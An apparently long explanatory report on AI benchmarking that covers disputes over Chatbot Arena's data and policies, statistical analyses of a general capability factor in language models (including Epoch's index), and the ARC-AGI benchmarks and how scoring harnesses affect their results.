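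Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. The Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues count those separately as open-weight models, which anyone can download even though not everything needed to recreate them is public, and put their share at 29.7%. The two groups total 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open.

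The Arena also retired models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list named only 47. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retirement can distort scores when visitors' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left before the increase would have too low a score. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the position of all four. The simulated models had very uneven abilities, so this shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. The Arena responded by promising to mark retired models clearly.

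### Training on Arena data

Access to prompts matters more if the prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by about 20% on average, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025. The prompts also reflect who visits the site. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned Chaucer.

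To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, using the same amount of training but making Arena conversations 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

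| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over to tasks outside the Arena. The Arena's team replies that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard as a substitute because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation was measured across existing models. Training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate with GPT-4o as judge more than its win rate with human voters, which would weaken the correlation.

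The MMLU result is also limited evidence, because a short round of training on chats would probably not teach a model much academic knowledge. The flat score shows that the ArenaHard gain did not come with broader knowledge, but not whether the model became better at tasks such as answering emails or explaining a medical letter. Open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better held-out test.

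The Arena's organizers see little wrong with this kind of training. According to The Decoder, they say that if testing and data help developers give millions of people what they prefer, "that's a positive thing." This defense is reasonable when Arena voters want the same things as a model's eventual users and can tell a correct answer from one that only looks good.

### How the rules changed

In July 2025 the Arena began discarding excess copies of its most common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The Arena also strengthened its filter for conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its identity. A new reweighting method reduced the influence of models that appeared often. This widened the confidence intervals, so more models tied.

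By September the rules explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants (LMArena, 2025). If a score used votes from before a model's release, the Arena would mark it as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. This addresses the luck involved in picking the best of many variants, as long as readers notice the label.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, contains the rules that most directly address the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score for a model before its official release must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

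Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these conditions and includes only some of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | The Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, including those a developer withdraws | Developers receive the results of private tests, and the public does not |
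| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants if the site has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | The Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable, or worse and more expensive than others |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty the most | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
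| List every retired model | A public list records all models retired from battles |

Willison had asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. The policy does not require this, so readers still cannot tell whether a new model's score comes from the only variant tested or the best of 27.

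## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the general factor

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns benchmark results into one score for each model, much as Chatbot Arena does with millions of votes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, created the index to compare models even when they haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Benchmarks become saturated so quickly that old and new models often have few informative tests in common. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a single "general capability" scale that combines 41 benchmarks.

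A single scale makes sense only if models that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on the others. They do, but researchers have measured the pattern in very different ways and disagree about what causes it.

### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula behind the index:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower slope. The Arena's formula has the same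 form, with a second model in place of the benchmark.

Software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the approach comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams.

Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
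|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

Y links the two benchmarks because it has a score on both. Its capability is 20 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark, since σ(0.1 × 20) is 0.88, and equal to the difficulty of the hard one. If Y's capability is 130, the difficulties are 110 and 130, X's capability is 110, and Z's is 140. Z therefore leads X by 30 points even though they have no test in common. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy benchmark and X would score 12% on the hard one.

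The example also shows how preparation can distort the index. If Y's developer had prepared Y for the hard benchmark and raised its score to 73%, that benchmark would appear 10 points easier. Z's estimated capability would then fall from 140 to 130, although Z's own score had not changed. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one prepared model has less effect. But if most new models are prepared for a benchmark, the formula cannot separate the effect of that preparation from capability.

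The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points ahead of another is predicted to score 88% on a benchmark where the other scores 50%, and 98% where the other scores 88%. Large differences in capability produce small differences in score near the maximum, so harder benchmarks are better for comparing the best models.

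The formula represents each model's capability with a single number, and Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Even so, the formula's predicted scores match the actual ones very closely, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One number therefore summarizes the scores well, though more than one ability could produce them.

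### Principal components and factors

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Researchers have since applied his methods to language models, treating each model as a test taker. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences in models' benchmark scores.

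The simplest way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, or PCA. Each model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its programming score up the side. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. A model's position along the length of the cloud is its first principal component, and its position across the width is its second. If the cloud is very thin, the first component contains nearly all the information in the two scores. With more benchmarks the cloud has more dimensions, but the method is the same.

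Researchers report how much of the total variance in scores each component explains. If there are K benchmarks with equal variances, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 therefore give a first component that explains 90% of the variance.

Factor analysis is closely related, but it treats each score as the result of a few hidden factors plus something specific to that test, such as measurement error. Researchers often rotate the factors, dividing the shared variation among them differently so that each factor corresponds to a recognizable group of tests. Rotation changes how much variation each factor explains, but not how well the factors together fit the data.

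### What the analyses found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM suite. They found three factors and interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling (predicting ordinary text) and reasoning. The factors were partly correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, for example.

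The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The analysis reached only 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. A second analysis using a different method found nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

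*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models with results on Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor covered knowledge and reading. They had expected four separate abilities below the general factor, but a statistical model with that structure did not fit.

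Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, so the general factor probably includes some skill at answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated their figure.

Epoch used newer and more varied benchmarks, including tests of software engineering, research mathematics and computer use. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights of similar size. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of models working as agents, and negative weights for visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so it was named "Claudiness." The five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component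 could equally describe what sets OpenAI's models apart.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first component explaining 90% of the variance in 19 models' published scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval (a programming test).

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis with rotation | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
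| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with one general and one smaller factor | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | PCA with missing scores filled in | About half for the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% for the first component |

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The number of benchmarks alone can change the share of variance that the first component explains, so this table does not show that general capability became more important between 2023 and 2026. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 75% of the variance with two benchmarks, 60% with five and 51% with forty. A study with five benchmarks will therefore tend to report a higher figure than one with dozens, even if the benchmarks are equally correlated.

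The results also depend on the method. The 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, which gives a minimum when the correlations are unequal, the first component from PCA on those tasks would explain about 58% of the variance or more. The same data can thus support both three factors and one dominant component. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the minimum is about 75%, well above the 65.6% they reported for the general factor alone.

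Krakauer avoided missing scores by using only models with scores on all five benchmarks. Epoch filled them in using the five most similar models, which probably hides some unusual strengths and weaknesses. Even unrelated scores produce a first component that explains some of the variance. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among his 19 models 10,000 times to destroy any real correlation, and in 5% of the shuffles the first component still explained more than 41% of the variance. His 90% is far above that, so the correlation is real, but the baseline for such percentages is the shuffled result rather than zero.

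### What size and release date contribute

A mixture of large and small models can make unrelated skills look related. Suppose that mathematics and programming scores are uncorrelated among models of the same size. Small models average 30% on both tests and large models 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. In a sample with equal numbers of each, size contributes 20², or 400, to the variance of each test's scores, and everything else contributes 100. The correlation between the two skills is then 400/500, or 0.8, entirely because of size.

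Model size correlates with the factors found in real data. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, model size correlated with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension and about 0.5 for the other two. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is effectively a proxy for model size.

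This criticism is fair when the goal is to distinguish abilities from one another. But size is also a cause of capability, so removing its effect removes real differences between models. That makes the analysis poorly suited to judging whether a 70-billion-parameter model is more useful than a 1-billion-parameter one.

Release date has a similar effect because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer estimated each benchmark's yearly trend, from 9 points on MMLU to 34 on MATH, and subtracted it from the scores. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The adjusted scores had an average correlation of 0.71, which also gives 77% under the formula for five benchmarks. Much of the general factor therefore remains among models of similar age, though those models can still differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

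### A reported decline

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers specialize. For seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. For seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. He says release dates cannot explain the drop because models within each period came out close together. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second about six, and a year's progress added 34 points on MATH. Improvement across the benchmarks over time could therefore have raised the earlier figure more than the later one.

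The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, general capability can create only smaller differences between them, while differences caused by luck and trouble with answer formats may not shrink as much. In the simple model S = G + E, a fall in var(G) weakens the correlations even if no developer has specialized. The samples are also small. With seven models, the first component of shuffled scores explained more than 58% of the variance in 5% of cases.

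Krakauer's lowest figure, 64%, comes from four models released from September 2024 onwards and tested on four benchmarks. He acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a change. With that few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance, whatever the scores. When he instead added models to one growing sample in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance.

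He also looked at what was left of the scores after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. However, most of this follows from the arithmetic. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they did here, the remainders of a model's scores must add up to about zero. If one remainder is high, others have to be low. With equal variances, the average correlation between K remainders is

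−1 / (K − 1),

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. MATH went with GPQA, and GSM8K with HumanEval, so hard reasoning problems and more routine ones may draw on partly different skills.

### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent." In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is increase that ability. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

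Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show whether models share one general ability or have separate abilities that each improve with the developer's budget. Suppose developers with small, medium and large budgets release models that score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 42, 58 and 81 in programming. These same scores could result whether each developer spent its whole budget on one general ability or divided it between a mathematics team and a programming team whose work had nothing in common.

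Training a model on mathematics alone should improve its programming in a deep world and leave it unchanged in a contingent one. Researchers who train models on some tasks and test them on others have found real but uneven transfer, so the truth seems to lie between the two extremes.

The data from Burnell and colleagues allow a rough natural experiment, because they include small versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, both called ada and both with 2.7 billion parameters. The two models scored almost the same on comprehension and reasoning, but on the language modeling factor GPT-3 scored −0.51 and InstructGPT −4.00. If instruction training was the main difference between them, it greatly damaged one ability and barely affected the others, which would be hard to explain if they all depended on a single ability. But predicting ordinary text is not an assistant's purpose, so the comparison is weaker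 evidence about skills that developers are trying to improve.

Epoch treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if a single ability improved performance on everything. But developers might also buy such data because training on it improves performance in other areas.

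The distinction matters for forecasting. In a contingent world, Epoch writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Capabilities could still grow broadly, but only as long as developers had the money to improve them all.

Epoch suggests testing an unusual ability that developers have not prepared for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. It is hard to know what counts as unusual without seeing the training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles meant to resist preparation, is one attempt at such a test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) is another, and adapts three psychological tests for language models. In one of them, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out.

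Haznitrama and colleagues first confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Their own tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks but also measured distinct abilities. For example, GPT-5's score in the box search rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it received a written description as well as an image. This looks like general capability with a specific weakness in vision. But they ran their own tests on only ten models. Psychologists have also used versions of these tests for decades, so descriptions of them are probably in the training data.

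### Rankings after the same fine-tuning

Developers prepare for some benchmarks more than others, which could make general capability look weaker than it is. In the experiment with 56 models, equal fine-tuning removed the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal fine-tuning also makes model rankings agree across benchmarks.

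They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks that had training questions of their own. For every benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on that benchmark's training questions and ranked the copies by their test scores. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

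A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open, a factual question test, with the others (τ) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics tests (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
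| Variance explained by the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Before fine-tuning, the two mathematics tests agreed little better than the average pair, so even a buyer choosing a model for mathematics could not safely have relied on just one of them.

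The fine-tuning could have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after all the models were released. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ = 0.78). This suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that pretraining had already produced. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

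The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200. The first component after fine-tuning rose with pretraining compute, so the agreement probably comes largely from larger models beating smaller ones on every test. The experiment does not show that rankings would agree as well among leading models of similar size. The method is also hard to extend to the many newer benchmarks that have no training questions, and to models that companies do not let outsiders fine-tune.

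The result supports part of the deep explanation, because more pretraining made models better prepared to learn many different tasks. But each copy was trained on the task it was tested on, so the experiment does not show that learning one task improves another. Developers might still have to train models for each skill separately. That could explain why the general factor is weaker in models as released, since their developers have trained them for different skills.

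### Predicting performance on new tasks

A measure of general capability should help predict how well a model will do on tasks not used to calculate it. A high percentage of explained variance does not guarantee this, because a component can fit noise in the existing scores.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares two ways of making such predictions, using Open LLM Leaderboard results on the tasks in BBH. The existing method, observational scaling laws, runs PCA on known scores and fits a curve that predicts the score on a new task from the components. According to the thesis, this method treats measurement error as if it were ability, and its main component is again a proxy for model size. The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses an LLM's size to help predict several capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict its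 scores, allowing for error in each test.

The new method predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately. It also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for the number of parameters in each, and no longer produced one dominant factor. The held-out tasks came from BBH, like the tasks used to estimate the capabilities, and were similar in style. Predicting success at a customer's own work would be a harder test.

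In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from the questions instead of the scores. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

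The researchers then tested 15 models and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate changed as questions demanded more. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, even if it is strong on other scales. For more precise predictions, they trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the model's past successes and failures. This program predicted success on new questions better than programs that worked directly from the questions' text, and its advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks.

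An average score cannot provide this kind of prediction. Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on AIME, which doesn't distinguish the easiest problem on the exam from the hardest and extrapolates poorly even to other mathematics benchmarks. The demand ratings also show where a benchmark measures something other than what its designers intended. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test, or also required other abilities.

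The abilities did not all respond to the same changes. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative demands and on understanding other people. This counts against a purely deep explanation, though 15 models from three families are limited evidence. The 18 scales also reflect human ideas about what makes a question hard, so a model's profile would not show a weakness that nobody thought to include.

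## ARC-AGI as a test meant to resist preparation

Epoch suggested testing models on an unusual ability that developers have not prepared for. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made a similar proposal in 2019 and published a set of puzzles to go with it. The puzzles grew into ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks that people can solve without training. When the third version was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, another model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in a second. Models may have become much better at unfamiliar problems, or developers may have found ways to prepare for the test despite its design.

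### Chollet's argument

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the premise that developers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. Its extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of a huge number of situations and responds to a new situation with the move for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could play any video game well but would be useless for anything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

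But training data can also make a system more general. FLAN and its successors improved on types of task that were absent from their training, which a lookup table could not do. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalize more strongly, but he insisted that a high score on a practiced task could not show that they did. The FLAN results don't refute his premise, which requires only that developers can sometimes increase a system's skill without making it more general.

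Chollet concludes that a skill score does not measure a machine's intelligence. It often does in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have been good at learning, but a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. He applies the same reasoning to GLUE and SuperGLUE. Developers know all the tasks in these benchmarks in advance, so adding more tasks only tests more skills. Critics point to the "AI effect", in which people stop counting an achievement as intelligent once a machine manages it. Chollet replies that they confuse the intelligence of the people who built the program with that of the program. He also defines intelligence before seeing the results, which is a better protection against changing the standard afterwards.

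Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training histories, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution differs from what the system could get from its training examples and initial knowledge. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2, but the first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 1.0. Dividing difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience gives 1.5 for the first system and 0.5 for the second, so the first counts as three times as intelligent on that task.

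*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it captures everything people mean by the word. For example, Chollet's definition gives a system almost no credit for a task it could already do, although that may be all a customer cares about. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only valid one. A more practical problem is that his formula depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which nobody can compute in general. A real test therefore cannot measure prior knowledge and experience exactly and can only try to limit both.

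Chollet's last premise is that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks people can do and assume only knowledge they are born with. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a universal scale on which humans have no special place. Chollet answers that human intelligence is specialized too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

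A set of puzzles may be a poor sample of the range of human abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection matters most for the benchmark, because developers can train systems to be good at such puzzles.

### The first version

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids, 3.3 on average, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle the rule completes a symmetrical pattern, and in another it moves a red shape until it touches a blue one. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and produce the exact result, including its size, within three tries.

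ARC limits experience by giving only a few examples of each puzzle. The rules involve only objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, so knowledge of language or history does not help. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 600 evaluation puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them individually. He also tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate artificially, because a developer who could generate thousands of similar ones could improve a system's skill by training it on them.

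Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, so the programmers supplied much of the relevant knowledge. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% by briefly training a model further during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks and their competitions and recounts this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

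Making models larger did little to raise scores on its own. Scores rose once models such as OpenAI's o3 reasoned at length before answering, and according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models in March 2026 still did poorly without such reasoning. The higher scores therefore reflected a real change in what models could do, which also proved useful in programming. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%.

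### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on invented puzzles

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives o3 a score of 3.0%. Later figures come from ARC Prize and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Those in the last row come from the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

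| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| NVARC, competition winner | 2025 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |

NVARC's score of 24% is a clear example of successful preparation. A team at NVIDIA took a model with 4 billion parameters, trained it on synthetic puzzles and continued training it during the test. It scored eight times as high as o3, which is far more capable in most other respects. Keeping the test puzzles private did not prevent this, because the team needed only puzzles of the same kind for training.

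A program can also get a moderate score with little knowledge of anything outside the benchmark. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide a search for short rules. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. A percentage score leaves out efficiency, including cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

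ARC Prize believes that the leading reasoning models have overfitted to the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally." *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private test puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practiced. In that case, the puzzles were not as hard to generate as Chollet hoped.

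As evidence, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test. The prompt represented colors as numbers without naming ARC-AGI or saying which number stood for which color. The model still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's color code, so it had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training. But the code is public, so this does not show that Google trained on millions of invented puzzles. It also does not show how much familiarity with ARC-AGI raised the model's score.

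### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small games. On each turn the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment.

To make preparation harder, ARC Prize published only 25 games. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and runs its competition on another 55 that it guards more tightly. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so testing them still creates a small risk that the semi-private games will leak. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. According to ARC Prize, one competitor in 2026 reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. The designers also checked new games against existing ones by writing programs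 to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

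ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1%, so low that their order meant very little. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. After ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to a more typical one, its revised table showed Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%.

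GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Squaring could make steady progress look sudden. A model scores 6% if it takes four times as many actions as a human, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 100% if it takes the same number. But ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so most of the rise probably came from models solving levels that earlier models had failed.

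### What the harness changes

ARC Prize's original policy excluded harnesses from official scores because their designers could build the strategy into them. Researchers at Duke University had used three public games to build a harness for Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score on a variant of another game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but the score on a further game stayed at 0.0%. ARC Prize concluded that such gains do not carry over to unseen games. However, ARC Prize's paper does not list either of these two games among the three the researchers started from, so the harness may have carried over to some new games and not others.

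Even the official tests needed software to pass information between the model and the game, and the design of that software greatly affected scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own setup kept the hidden reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, a step called compaction. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

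ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its developer's features for managing long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, this means keeping hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games.

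| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
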